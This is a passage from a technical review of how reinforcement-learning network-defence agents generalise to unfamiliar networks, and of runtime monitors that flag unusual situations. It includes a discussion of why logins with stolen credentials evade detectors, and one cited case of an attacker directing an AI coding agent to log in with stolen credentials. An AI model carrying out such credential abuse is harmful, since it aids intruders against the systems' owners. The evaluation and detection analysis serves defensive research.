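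Their experiment in CAGE Challenge 2 does include this control. The total score is the sum of the average results against two attackers at three episode lengths. On the familiar network, the fixed-order policy scored −57.30, slightly better than the any-order policies at −60.14 and −62.08, so a test on that network alone would have favoured it. The researchers then reordered all the machines in the agents' input and changed nothing else. The fixed-order policy fell to −1,950.72, close to the −1,999 of an agent that chooses actions at random, while the scores of the any-order policies changed by less than 2%.

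The any-order policies are certain to produce this outcome because their calculation does not depend on the order, so testing them mainly checks that the program works as designed. Changing the number of machines is a more demanding test. Adding one machine lowered both policies' scores slightly. Removing an enterprise server hurt the policy without the network summary, which rarely defended the user machines, but had little effect on the other. Both policies had difficulty when the researchers added eight user machines.

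Eight more machines also give the attacker more to compromise. Without a defender trained on the enlarged network for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of that drop came from having more machines to defend and how much from the network being unfamiliar.

### New addresses on the same network

A smaller change can also cause a large drop. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used six versions of one office network that differed only in their addresses. The agents were attackers in a simulator called NetSecGame, but a defender's policy can also come to depend on an irrelevant detail. Agents that needed training used five versions, and the sixth was the test. An agent won an episode if it reached its goal within 100 steps.

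They compared several types of agent:

- Two DQN agents received twelve numbers about each possible action, with no addresses among them. They differed in how they stored past experience.
- A DDQN agent, a variant of DQN, used a language model to convert a full text description of the network, addresses included, into numbers.
- A conceptual agent replaced each address with a description of the machine, such as the services it offered.
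- MAML and Reptile are meta-learning methods, which train a policy so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. These agents practised on the withheld addresses before their test.
- ReAct prompted a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to choose each action and had no training on the task.
- LLM-BERT used the same model to analyse the situation, but smaller models chose the action. The smaller models had learned from records of ReAct on the five training versions.

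| Agent | Win rate on familiar addresses | Win rate on withheld addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | No training | 6.0% |
| DQN, one store of experience | 25.2%, from a separately trained agent | 2.1% |
| DQN, two stores of experience | 35.4%, from a separately trained agent | 2.5% or 3.1% |
| DDQN | 100% or 0% | 0% |
| Reptile | No stable level | 2.8% |
| MAML | 35–42% late in training | 40.0% |
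| Conceptual | About 95% in four of five training runs | 65.5% |
| LLM-BERT | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| ReAct | No training | 95.1% |

Where the table gives two figures, the paper reports both. DDQN's drop cannot be stated because the main results give it a win rate of 100% in all five training versions, but a later analysis of its behaviour puts its win rate on familiar addresses at zero. The agent trained on the five versions one after another, so it may have mastered each and then forgotten the earlier ones, though the researchers do not offer this explanation. They did find direct evidence that addresses affected its input. When they converted the same situations into numerical input under four sets of addresses, the results formed four separate clusters, so the agent received very different numbers for situations that called for the same action.

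The DQN results show why the control should use the same trained agent. The researchers report an average drop of 28 percentage points, but the figures for familiar versions come from agents trained and tested on one version, while those for withheld versions come from agents trained on five. In the analysis of behaviour, the five-version agent with one store of experience won less often than random play even on familiar addresses, and its input contained no addresses. Much of its apparent drop may therefore reflect a failure to learn from five versions rather than the change to new addresses.

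The conceptual agent's drop is clearer, at about 30 points. However, most of its training runs stopped as soon as a test reached 95%, which can happen partly by luck, so its usual win rate on familiar addresses may have been somewhat lower. Its win rate in the withheld test is an average over 100 random seeds, but the seeds varied only the testing of a finished policy, so they do not show how much retraining would change the result.

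MAML showed no clear drop, but it had 150 practice episodes on the withheld addresses. That is a fair test for an agent that will have a safe practice period after deployment. To practise this way, a network defender would need someone to attack the real network 150 times.

LLM-BERT's win rate hardly changed with the new addresses, but its average episode lengthened from 39.7 to 57.7 steps and its average reward fell from 12.5 to −6.5. Recording only wins would have missed this decline.

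ReAct had the best result on the withheld version, winning 250 of 263 episodes. Its win rate varied substantially among the other five versions even though it had not trained on any of the six, so the withheld version may have been one of the easier ones. Ondřej and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few withheld versions and recommend using more.

### A different simulator

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained attack policies in a simulator called CyberWheel and moved them to another, NetSecGame, without retraining them. The simulators use different formats for observations and actions, so the researchers wrote a translation between them. They also tried adding a neural network that adjusts the observations until a second network can no longer tell which simulator they came from. Each condition in NetSecGame had three seeds of 500 episodes.

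| Translation | Win rate in CyberWheel | Win rate in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| None, with inputs padded to the right length | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-written, with learned alignment | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Random actions won 0.2% of episodes in NetSecGame, so all three policies carried over something useful.

Learned alignment reduced the drop from 51.7 points to 15.3 because the aligned policy started at a lower score. It did no better in NetSecGame, where the difference of 2.2 points is close to its standard error of about 1.8, even before allowing for variation between seeds. Saika and colleagues take the smaller drop as evidence that the aligned policy depends less on features specific to CyberWheel. That may be true, but it gives someone choosing a policy to deploy in NetSecGame no reason to prefer the aligned one, so an assessor should report both scores.

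Alignment made a much larger difference in CyberBattleSim, a simulator whose format is less like CyberWheel's. The policy won none of its episodes with the hand-written translation alone and all 20 with alignment. The alignment network had trained on observations from both simulators, collected with random actions, so the researchers had withheld the new simulator from the policy but not from the whole system. A developer could similarly train an alignment network on recordings from the runtime network, if they were available before deployment.

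The fall from 99.1% to 47.4% cannot be attributed to a single cause from these results, because changing the simulator changes the observations, the available actions, the task length and the scoring all at once.

The paper's abstract also reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.085 between transferred policies and policies native to the emulated environment, and describes this as strong similarity in behaviour. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with 0 for identical sets. Here it compares the shares of five types of action in policies transferred to a simulator called NASim with the shares in a reference policy that ran on NASim's emulated machines. It was 0.085 for a policy from NetSecGame and 0.087 for one from CyberWheel.

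These figures do not show that the transferred policies work on emulated machines. The paper gives no win rate for them there, leaves full emulation results to future work, and calls direct emulation an open challenge. The original CyberWheel policy, without translation, had an only slightly higher divergence of 0.111, and the researchers label its result "no win". Two policies can also use each type of action equally often while choosing different targets or acting in a different order.

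### How many withheld environments are enough

An agent that passes every test may still fail in a substantial share of new environments. To estimate how large that share could be, the assessor first has to define failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as failed if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. This rule prevents an agent from appearing safe merely because its episodes end early. An assessor might decide that a network-defence agent fails on a network if the intruder reaches the operational server in more than 1% of episodes, or if the agent interrupts users' work for longer than an agreed time. The assessor has to set these limits before seeing the results.

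Suppose the agent would fail in a share $p$ of the environments it could meet. The chance that it passes in all of $N$ independently drawn environments is $(1-p)^N$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p_{\max})^N = 0.05, \qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

For 20 environments, $p_{\max}$ is 0.139, so an agent that passes all 20 could still fail in about one in seven environments.

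| Withheld environments, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the agent fails in one of the 20, the limit rises to about 22%. GS and colleagues use the general form of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $k$ failures, the bound is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. For numerical properties, such as sensor noise, they repeat the test at many levels and map the conditions under which the limit stays acceptably low.

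The calculation requires independent trials, and for a question about new networks, each network is one trial. If an agent succeeds in all 100 episodes on each of 20 networks, entering 2,000 trials into the formula gives a limit of 0.15%, but that limit applies to further episodes spread over the same 20 networks. The limit for new networks is still 14%. The single withheld set of addresses in the study by Ondřej and colleagues also counts as one trial, however many episodes each agent played on it.

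Networks can also be less independent than they appear. If a company builds its 20 test networks from four templates, and the agent always does equally well on networks from the same template, the company has only four independent trials, and the limit for four passes is 53%.

Developers can also make a withheld set unreliable by testing on it repeatedly. An agent with a true failure rate of 13.9% has a 5% chance of passing all 20 environments. If developers test ten such agents and the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, and they may then deploy it as though it had been their only candidate. They need a fresh set of environments for the final test.

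Like the guarantees based on training environments, the limit applies to the runtime environment only if that environment comes from the same population as the test environments.

### Changes that nobody thought to test

Test designers can withhold only what they think to vary. While building their defender, Sandoval and colleagues found that CybORG produced connections between machines that its configuration file did not list. Their policy could still operate with these connections, but the researchers had not planned them as a test. A team that designed its withheld networks from the configuration file would have had no reason to include such connections.

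An assessor might withhold one type of traffic flood from the defender trained against denial-of-service attacks and find that the agent handles it well. That result would not show how the agent handles an authentication breach. Researchers in intrusion detection withhold whole classes of attack, but this simulator has no breach to withhold. Unless somebody adds one, the agent can pass every withheld test and be deployed without ever having faced a breach.

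## Detecting unfamiliar situations at run time

A runtime monitor that checks whether an agent's situation resembles its training can detect a breach that nobody added to the simulator, as long as the breach makes the situation look unusual. Samaddar and colleagues built such a monitor for their CAGE Challenge 2 defender.

### A table of recorded transitions

The method has three phases:

1. The researchers run the finished policy against one scripted attacker for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps and record every transition. This gives a million transitions per attacker and took almost 27 hours for each.
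2. For every pair of state and action, they store which states followed and how often. This takes about four minutes.
3. During operation, the monitor looks up the previous state and action after each step. It flags the new state if that state never followed the pair in the records, or if the transition's frequency does not exceed a threshold $\rho$.

Suppose the records contain 200 cases where one server showed signs of an intruder and the agent restored it. The signs disappeared in 190 cases and remained in ten. If the server is in the same state again, the agent restores it, and signs of an intruder then appear on a different machine, the monitor raises a flag because the records contain no such outcome.

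The store, which Samaddar and colleagues call a probabilistic neural network, works like a lookup table, since it returns only records whose state and action match exactly. The defender's state has 52 bits, with two bits per host for the type of activity and two for how far the attacker has compromised the host. That allows about 4.5 quadrillion states, and the agent has 145 actions. The table stays manageable because the simulator reaches only a small fraction of the possible states.

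Exact matching makes a flag easy to explain, but it ignores similarity. The monitor treats a state that differs from a common one in a single bit the same as one that differs in all 52. A new machine would add four bits to every state, and no record would match until someone rebuilt the table. Flags also tend to come in runs. If a state is missing from the records, the records contain no successor to it, so the monitor flags the next step as well.

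### Why a tiny threshold flags almost everything

Samaddar and colleagues ran 1,000 more episodes against each attacker. They counted an episode as flagged if the monitor flagged at least one of its 100 transitions.

| Threshold $\rho$ | Flagged episodes, Meander | Flagged episodes, B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

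At zero, the monitor flags only transitions that never occurred in the records. (The paper's formal definition flags probabilities below $\rho$, which at zero would flag nothing. Its algorithm flags anything not above $\rho$, and only that version fits the results.)

If "frequency" means a transition's share of all one million records, a threshold of 0.00001 corresponds to ten occurrences, so a transition must now occur at least eleven times to pass, where once was enough before. Each transition below that count is rare, but there can be many of them, and an episode has 100 chances to include one. If 1.5% of steps were this rare and the steps were independent, about 78% of episodes would contain at least one such transition. At 6% of steps, 99.8% of episodes would.

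The paper's notation does not specify whether the frequency is joint, as in this calculation, or conditional on the previous state and action. The conditional version would divide by the number of times that state-action pair occurred, so a transition that happened once after a pair seen 200 times would have a frequency of 0.005 and exceed every threshold in the table. Only a pair with at least 100,000 occurrences could have a recorded outcome at or below 0.00001, and a million records can contain at most ten such pairs. The results are therefore easier to explain with the joint frequency. Anyone reusing the monitor needs to decide which frequency to use, because only a joint threshold flags the normal outcome of a rare situation.

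Samaddar and colleagues set the threshold to zero for their other experiments. They report no values between zero and 0.00001, so it is unclear whether requiring two or three occurrences would have worked.

The 16 episodes flagged at zero contained no new attack. The attacker, network and policy were the same as in the records, so these flags mark situations that the training environment can produce but had not produced in a million steps. The total probability of such situations is the missing mass, which the Good–Turing method estimates. It is larger for Meander than for B_line because Meander makes more random choices, and longer recording would reduce it for both.

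### An attacker withheld from the monitor

The researchers then used RedSwitch, the attacker that starts as Meander and changes to B_line partway through. When the agent had a policy and a table for both strategies, the monitor raised a flag one step after the change.

For a harder test, they removed the policy and the table for B_line, so the monitor had only records of Meander. They report that it still detected the change promptly over up to 1,000 episodes, but they give no rate of missed changes. The monitor raised far more flags per episode than when the agent knew both strategies. An agent that knows B_line can change to the right policy and table, after which the flags mostly stop, but an agent that knows only Meander cannot. The higher count therefore does not mean that the monitor is more sensitive to unknown attackers.

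B_line was new to this monitor, but it uses the same kinds of action as Meander on the same network. It probably stood out because it heads for the operational server before taking over every host in a subnet, which leads to combinations of compromised hosts that Meander rarely or never produces. An authentication breach may not produce such a combination, and the monitor cannot flag an intruder who leaves the 52 bits unchanged.

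### How many flags are real

Suppose one episode in 1,000 holds an unfamiliar attack, and the monitor catches all of these but also flags 1.5% of the other episodes, its rate against Meander. The chance that a flagged episode holds an unfamiliar attack is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.015} \approx 0.063,$$

or about 1 in 16. In 100,000 episodes, the monitor would raise 100 correct flags and about 1,500 false ones. With B_line's rate of 0.1%, half the flags would be real. With the 78.2% that B_line reached at a threshold of 0.00001, it would be about 1 in 780.

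Whether 1 in 16 is acceptable depends on how many flags the experts have to check. If a step lasts five seconds, as in the emulated network of FOE-Dreamer, an episode takes just over eight minutes and the monitor produces two or three false flags a day, which one person could check. A security company with 200 such networks would have to check about 520 false flags a day, and its staff might stop looking closely after so many false alarms.

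The rate on a real network is also likely to be higher than 1.5%. Samaddar and colleagues measured it in the simulator that supplied the records, and a real network has transitions that are not in those records, such as an employee switching a machine back on. The assessor can measure the real rate by running the monitor on the network for a few weeks with the agent's actions disabled, although the table would then contain few records of what happens when the agent does nothing.

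### Predicting the next state

A lookup table does not suit a robot because its joint angles almost never repeat exactly. Most detectors for reinforcement learning agents were developed for simulated robots and games. Many of them learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. These detectors raise an alarm when the actual state is far from the prediction.

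In the best-known version, PEDM, several neural networks each predict a range of possible next states. PEDM draws samples from all of these predictions and measures the distance from the actual state to the nearest sample. The networks must have learned the training environment well, or familiar transitions will produce large errors too.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted each detector to 30 normal episodes and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, a third of the way through an episode. The AUROC here is the chance that a detector scores a step with a fault higher than a normal one.

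| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty ones | Average delay, out of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Window statistics | Averages, trends and similar features of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density estimate | How rare the state is in the training data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
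| Ensemble disagreement | How far several predictions differ | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in compressing and rebuilding the state | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average training state | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast similar runs move apart | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Total drift from a normal value | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

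The dynamics model separated faulty from normal steps best but raised its alarm very late. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on held-back normal data, and many faulty steps scored above normal ones but below this threshold. Episodes without an alarm also count as a delay of 334 steps. No detector performed best on every fault.

The hardest fault to detect changed the spacecraft's motion only when the main engine fired. The dynamics model again ranked these steps best, with an AUROC of 0.636, but it never raised an alarm. A network defender would face a similar fault if ending an intruder's session worked in the simulator but failed on the real network, because only the steps in which the agent used that action would look wrong.

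Dynamics models can also miss a situation that is unfamiliar but predictable. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out that an agent may enter a region it never visited in training, where each action still has the effect the model predicts. The prediction error then stays low, whereas Samaddar's lookup table would flag the first unrecorded state.

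### Comparisons that mislead

A detector's score often rises during a normal episode, for example because the model predicts landings less accurately than flight. If researchers compare late, faulty steps with early, normal ones, this rise inflates the detector's measured accuracy. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each faulty step with the same step of a normal run from the same starting conditions. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, this comparison lowered the Lyapunov detector's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539.

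Their later comparison covered 15 detectors and six tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. When they scored normal runs as though a fault had begun partway through, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect the nonexistent fault. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.958, but on only four kinds of fault, so this result isn't comparable with the 0.874 from the earlier test. That detector compared how well one model predicted each transition forwards with how well another predicted it backwards. A version without the backward model separated faulty from normal steps about as well and raised alarms sooner, so they recommend the simpler version. Averaging the score over 20 steps improved the AUROC by 0.040, and giving the detector the agent's action as an input improved it by 0.010.

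The choice of faults can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that uses only two statistics for each measurement: its average over the last ten steps, and how close the latest value is to the earlier ones. In tests with noise that carries over from one step to the next, as a drifting sensor's would, PEDM scored between 0.50 and 0.66 in 21 of 24 settings, while DEEDEE scored between 0.70 and 0.96 in all 24. But in tests that severely altered the effect of a robot arm's actions, PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE only 0.65 to 0.72.

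None of these comparisons includes a network defender. Samaddar and colleagues built their own monitor because the detectors they knew of were for continuous states, and they did not test it against an adapted version of any of those detectors. Their percentage of flagged episodes also cannot be compared directly with a percentage of flagged steps, because a detector that flags 38% of normal steps would probably flag nearly every 100-step episode.

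### Disagreement between models

Ensemble disagreement measures how far the models' predictions differ from one another. Unlike PEDM, it does not require the actual outcome, so it can give a warning before the agent acts. It relies on the predictions differing where the models had little training data, and it fails when the models share a mistake, as the ten models of the simulated alert rate did. Comparing predicted with actual alerts could reveal that mistake, provided somebody established which hosts the attacker controlled.

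### Conformal tests

A conformal test compares a new case with cases held back from training and raises an alarm if the new case is more unusual than nearly all of them. It can measure unusualness with any score, including a dynamics model's prediction error. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs of each task and sets the alarm threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. If another successful run comes from the same source, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new run has a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of triggering a false alarm.

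The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of 19 runs. About one set in seven would give a threshold that flags more than 10% of successful runs. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would require 999 held-back runs. A simulator can supply them easily, but on a real network somebody would have to verify that all 999 were free of attacks.

This guarantee limits false alarms only while conditions match the held-back runs, and it does not guarantee any rate of detecting new situations. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim to guarantee a detection rate as well, in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector uses five neural networks to reconstruct the new state given the previous one, and it raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors reach a threshold.

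That threshold is based only on errors in the training environment. At a tolerance of 5%, the published algorithm sets it just above the smallest 5% of those errors, so in any one network about 95% of familiar transitions also exceed it. The detection guarantee depends on a changed environment producing errors at least as large as the familiar ones, which calibration on familiar data cannot establish. Requiring all five networks to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms but also weakens the guarantee. If the five networks' errors were independent, both the false-alarm rate and the guaranteed detection rate would be about 77%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms.

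Their scores still ranked situations fairly well. On each of four simulated control tasks, the detector's overall AUROC was higher than that of four other detectors, and it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across the tasks. However, some of those detectors were not designed for every type of change, and their averages leave out the types they could not handle.

### Testing whether performance has dropped

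A monitor can also ignore familiarity and check whether the agent is doing worse than it should. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, first train a policy with a guaranteed upper limit on its average cost in the training environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then observe the cost in $n$ new environments. If the average exceeds the limit by $\tau$, the probability of a result at least this bad without any real deterioration is at most

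$$e^{-2n\tau^2}.$$

This holds as long as the limit itself is correct, which in their examples it is with 99% confidence.

In one experiment, a robot arm trained to lift mugs, with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%, was given bowls instead. The test detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. If the guarantee still held, the formula puts the probability of three or more failures in four attempts at no more than 3.4%. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the failure rate rose to 20%, the test would typically need about 150 attempts to bring the corresponding probability below 5%.

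The method can also confirm that performance has not deteriorated, and it returns "unknown" when the evidence supports neither conclusion. Farid and colleagues compared it with two common detectors on a drone that avoids obstacles. Unlike the other two, their detector reacted only to changes that affected the drone's performance.

This monitor assumes that the robot can measure how badly it performed after each episode. A robot arm can detect whether it lifted a mug, but a deployed network defender mostly lacks such a signal, so the monitor would be hard to use on a real network, even though it would be easy to test in the CAGE simulators. It also detects a problem only after harm has occurred, and one successful breach may do more harm than a hundred dropped mugs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts the idea to predictive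 models by continuously testing whether their average loss has risen too far above its normal level.

### Unfamiliar and harmful situations

A monitor that measures unfamiliarity helps predict harm only if unfamiliarity and harm tend to occur together. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, a robotics study from 2026, five unfamiliarity scores predicted a real robot's failures with balanced accuracies between 0.54 and 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5.

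Large changes in the data can improve a model's accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) classifies a change as harmful if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points on 1,280 cases, the most that sampling error could plausibly explain. In one dataset on adult incomes, the data changed substantially and accuracy rose, but a detector that checks only the data would still raise an alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) finds the same weakness in earlier methods for detecting shifts, and notes that measuring harm directly requires correct answers, which are often expensive or unavailable after deployment.

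The cause of a change matters too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same shift can come from a change in the population or a fault in the system that prepares the data. For a network defender, a sudden fall in alerts could mean fewer attacks or a broken sensor. Leest and colleagues reproduce the observed change on data with known answers to estimate how it affects the model. An assessor could do something similar by replaying the change in the simulator. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that monitors also check the sensors and the flow of data directly. In the cyber-range evaluation, a check that every machine was still reporting could have revealed the one that lacked its monitoring software.

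Checking for both unfamiliarity and predicted danger can work better than checking for either alone. Shithil and Liu tested this on robots with a safety system that overrides an action if it looks dangerous or if the system has too little evidence to judge. Across three tasks, the combined check led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than predicted danger alone, and 31.1% fewer than lack of evidence alone. But the system learned to predict danger from recorded failures, and the denial-of-service defender has no recorded breaches to learn from.

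Every monitor described here also depends on what the agent's actions reveal. If a defender never analyses a quiet server, its monitor is unlikely to detect that something there is different. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) note in *GalilAI* that an agent can miss a change in a part of its environment that its policy never explores, and they propose an agent that runs experiments to look for changes.

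## Authentication breaches that look like normal use

A defender can miss an intruder who logs in with an employee's password and does only what that employee might do, even if the defender analyses the server at every step.

### How login checks fail

Authentication is the check that users are who they say they are. A user gives a name and some evidence, such as a password or a code from a phone. If the evidence matches the system's records, the system issues a session token, a long random string that the user's computer attaches to every later request. The system then checks the token instead of asking for the password again.

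An attacker with stolen credentials can pass a login check that is working as designed. To hijack a session, the attacker copies the token after the real user has logged in, which avoids the password and usually any second factor. A faulty login check may accept invalid evidence, or skip the second factor because an old login protocol does not support one. Exploiting a software flaw often takes an unusual request, and a copied token may appear on two machines at once, but a login with a stolen password leaves a record much like that of any other successful login.

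MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017, last revised May 2026) is the ATT&CK entry on the misuse of existing accounts. Attackers use these accounts to get in, stay in, gain privileges and avoid detection, and some use no malware because it would make them easier to notice. Former employees' accounts are especially useful because their owners aren't there to notice strange activity. The entry's examples include the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, log in with stolen credentials.

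### How often breaches begin this way

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Attackers first got in through credential abuse in 13% of breaches, software vulnerabilities in 31%, and phishing in 16%. Attackers who get in another way often use stolen credentials later, and the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage. SecurityWeek reports that in the cloud intrusions investigated by the security firm Mandiant, attackers first got in through stolen credentials in 16% of cases and software exploits in 6%.

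Credential theft may leave no trace on the victim's network. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), brokers package stolen credentials and sell them to ransomware groups. For half of the ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked before the attack, the leak came within the preceding 95 days.

Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data reached someone unauthorised. Most denial-of-service attacks do not count, because they interrupt a service without taking data. The defender in the running example learned to keep a service available, and an intruder who quietly reads the payroll files does not interrupt it.

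### What the agent would observe

A breach can give the agent an observation that never appeared in training. For example, an intruder might copy a large database to an outside address, when no simulated user or attacker ever sent that much data out of the server. A monitor can flag the transfer as unfamiliar, but the policy will still choose one of its usual actions, perhaps blocking the busiest address. That might stop the copying, though the stolen password would still work.

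A breach can also produce familiar observations in an unfamiliar order. In CAGE Challenge 2, the attacker finds a server's services, exploits one and then raises its privileges. An intruder with an administrator's password can go straight to full control. If the training records contain the states before and after this jump, but never consecutively, a monitor that checks each state separately will pass both. The transition table that Samaddar and colleagues built would flag the jump.

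However, that table can miss an unfamiliar sequence of several transitions. Restoring a server to a clean copy does not change an employee's password, so the intruder can log in again. Signs of the intruder might appear, vanish when the agent restores the server, and then return, five times in a row. Each transition may be common in the records even if the whole sequence never occurred, so a monitor needs a longer memory to notice it.

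Finally, a breach may not change anything the agent records. In CAGE Challenge 2, the agent has only four bits per host, which encode activity and degree of compromise. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) lists the values of the compromise bits as 00 for none, 01 for user-level and 11 for privileged. None of the four bits records which account is in use, or the device or place it is being used from.

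Suppose an employee logs in to a server one morning, and the bits show ordinary activity and no compromise. If an intruder logs in the next morning with the same password, the bits will be the same unless something recognises the login as hostile. On a real network, a detector has to set the compromise bits, and one that searches for malware or exploits will find neither in this login.

When two events produce the same 52 bits, any policy or monitor that uses only those bits has to treat them alike. The intrusion score in the 2026 paper adds 1 point for each host with a user-level compromise and 10 for each with a privileged one, so a network with this intruder in it would score zero, the same as one with no intruder.

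The encoding shows that such a breach is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. Intruders often stay unnoticed for a long time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days overall, and 122 days each for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and log in with accounts their employers gave them. At five seconds per step, 14 days is about 242,000 steps, while an episode in the monitor's records has 100.

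### What the CAGE experiments tested

The 2025 paper on the monitor opens with an authentication breach, but its experiments do not include one. The 2026 paper, which uses the same simulator and attack scripts, lists five attacker actions: finding other machines, finding services on a machine, exploiting a service, raising privileges, and disrupting the operational service. Valid Accounts is not among the techniques listed.

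The one partial overlap is in raising privileges, which is a goal in ATT&CK. MITRE lists valid accounts as one way to reach it, but the simulator's action raises the attacker's privileges on a host without using any employee's account or login.

The researchers withheld B_line from the monitor, but this tested only a new order of known actions. The experiment also nearly reverses its motivating example, in which an agent trained on denial of service meets an intrusion, because the agent in the simulator trains on intrusions whose final aim is to deny a service. The monitor's success against B_line is evidence about how it handles changes of route, but provides little evidence about how it handles stolen passwords.

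The 2026 paper adds a model that infers the attacker's hidden action from two successive observations and the defender's own action. The model identified the action and the target host in 95.3% of cases against B_line and 77.7% against Meander. It can report only five types of action, and a login with a stolen password is not one of them, so it could not report such a login even if the observation bits did change.

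### A limit on every detector

How well any detector can do depends on how much the attack changes what it observes. Let $P(o)$ be the probability of observation $o$ without the attack and $Q(o)$ its probability during the attack. A detector raises an alarm for some set $A$ of observations, so its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and its detection rate is $Q(A)$. The difference is

$$Q(A) - P(A) = \sum_{o \in A} [Q(o) - P(o)] \;\le \sum_{o:\,Q(o) > P(o)} [Q(o) - P(o)].$$

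The inequality holds because the sum is largest when $A$ contains exactly the observations that the attack makes more likely. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, the same measure of mismatch as in the simulation lemma. So the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most this distance. The same limit applies to detectors that raise some alarms at random, since they average over different choices of $A$.

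With a distance of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is therefore at most 6%. If the breach changes nothing the agent records, the distance is zero, and no detector can do better than picking moments at random.

A detector may also fall well short of the limit. Take two invented cases, both with a distance of 0.05:

- Strange traffic appears in 1% of time steps without the attack and in 6% with it. Flagging all strange traffic gives 1% false alarms and 6% detection, exactly the limit.
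- Busy traffic appears in 20% of time steps without the attack and in 25% with it. To keep false alarms at 1%, the detector can flag only one busy step in 20, and it then detects 1.25%.

Watching for longer can improve detection. If the steps are independent, the distance over $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-d)^n$, where $d$ is the distance for one step. For $d = 0.05$ and 20 steps, this bound is 0.64, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 65% of attacks. In the strange-traffic case, raising an alarm at two or more strange steps out of 20 would detect about 34% of attacks, with a 1.7% false alarm rate.

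When $d = 0$ for a single step, the formula gives zero however long the detector runs. But the formula assumes that steps are independent, and that assumption fails when they occur in an unfamiliar order. An attack can leave the frequency of each observation unchanged but alter how often one follows another, so a monitor that checks transitions can detect attacks that are missed by checking single states.

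Better software cannot overcome the limit, because no computation on an observation can separate $P$ from $Q$ more than the observation itself does. To separate them further, the defender has to record something new or take an action that reveals more.

Nobody can calculate the distance for a previously unseen attack. Experiments do give a minimum for the attacks they include, because the distance is at least any detector's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate.

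### Withholding whole classes of attack

Researchers in intrusion detection can run the test that the CAGE simulator does not allow. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of network traffic recorded over five days. Each record describes one connection with 82 numbers, such as packet sizes and timing. Zaro trained four models on harmless traffic and five of six attack families, then tested them on the family left out, with five random seeds. The alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic.

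When training included all six families, every model detected at least 99.9% of attacks. The table gives the detection rates for withheld families. The random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and the other two models are neural networks.

| Withheld family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, one source | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
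| Denial of service, many sources | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
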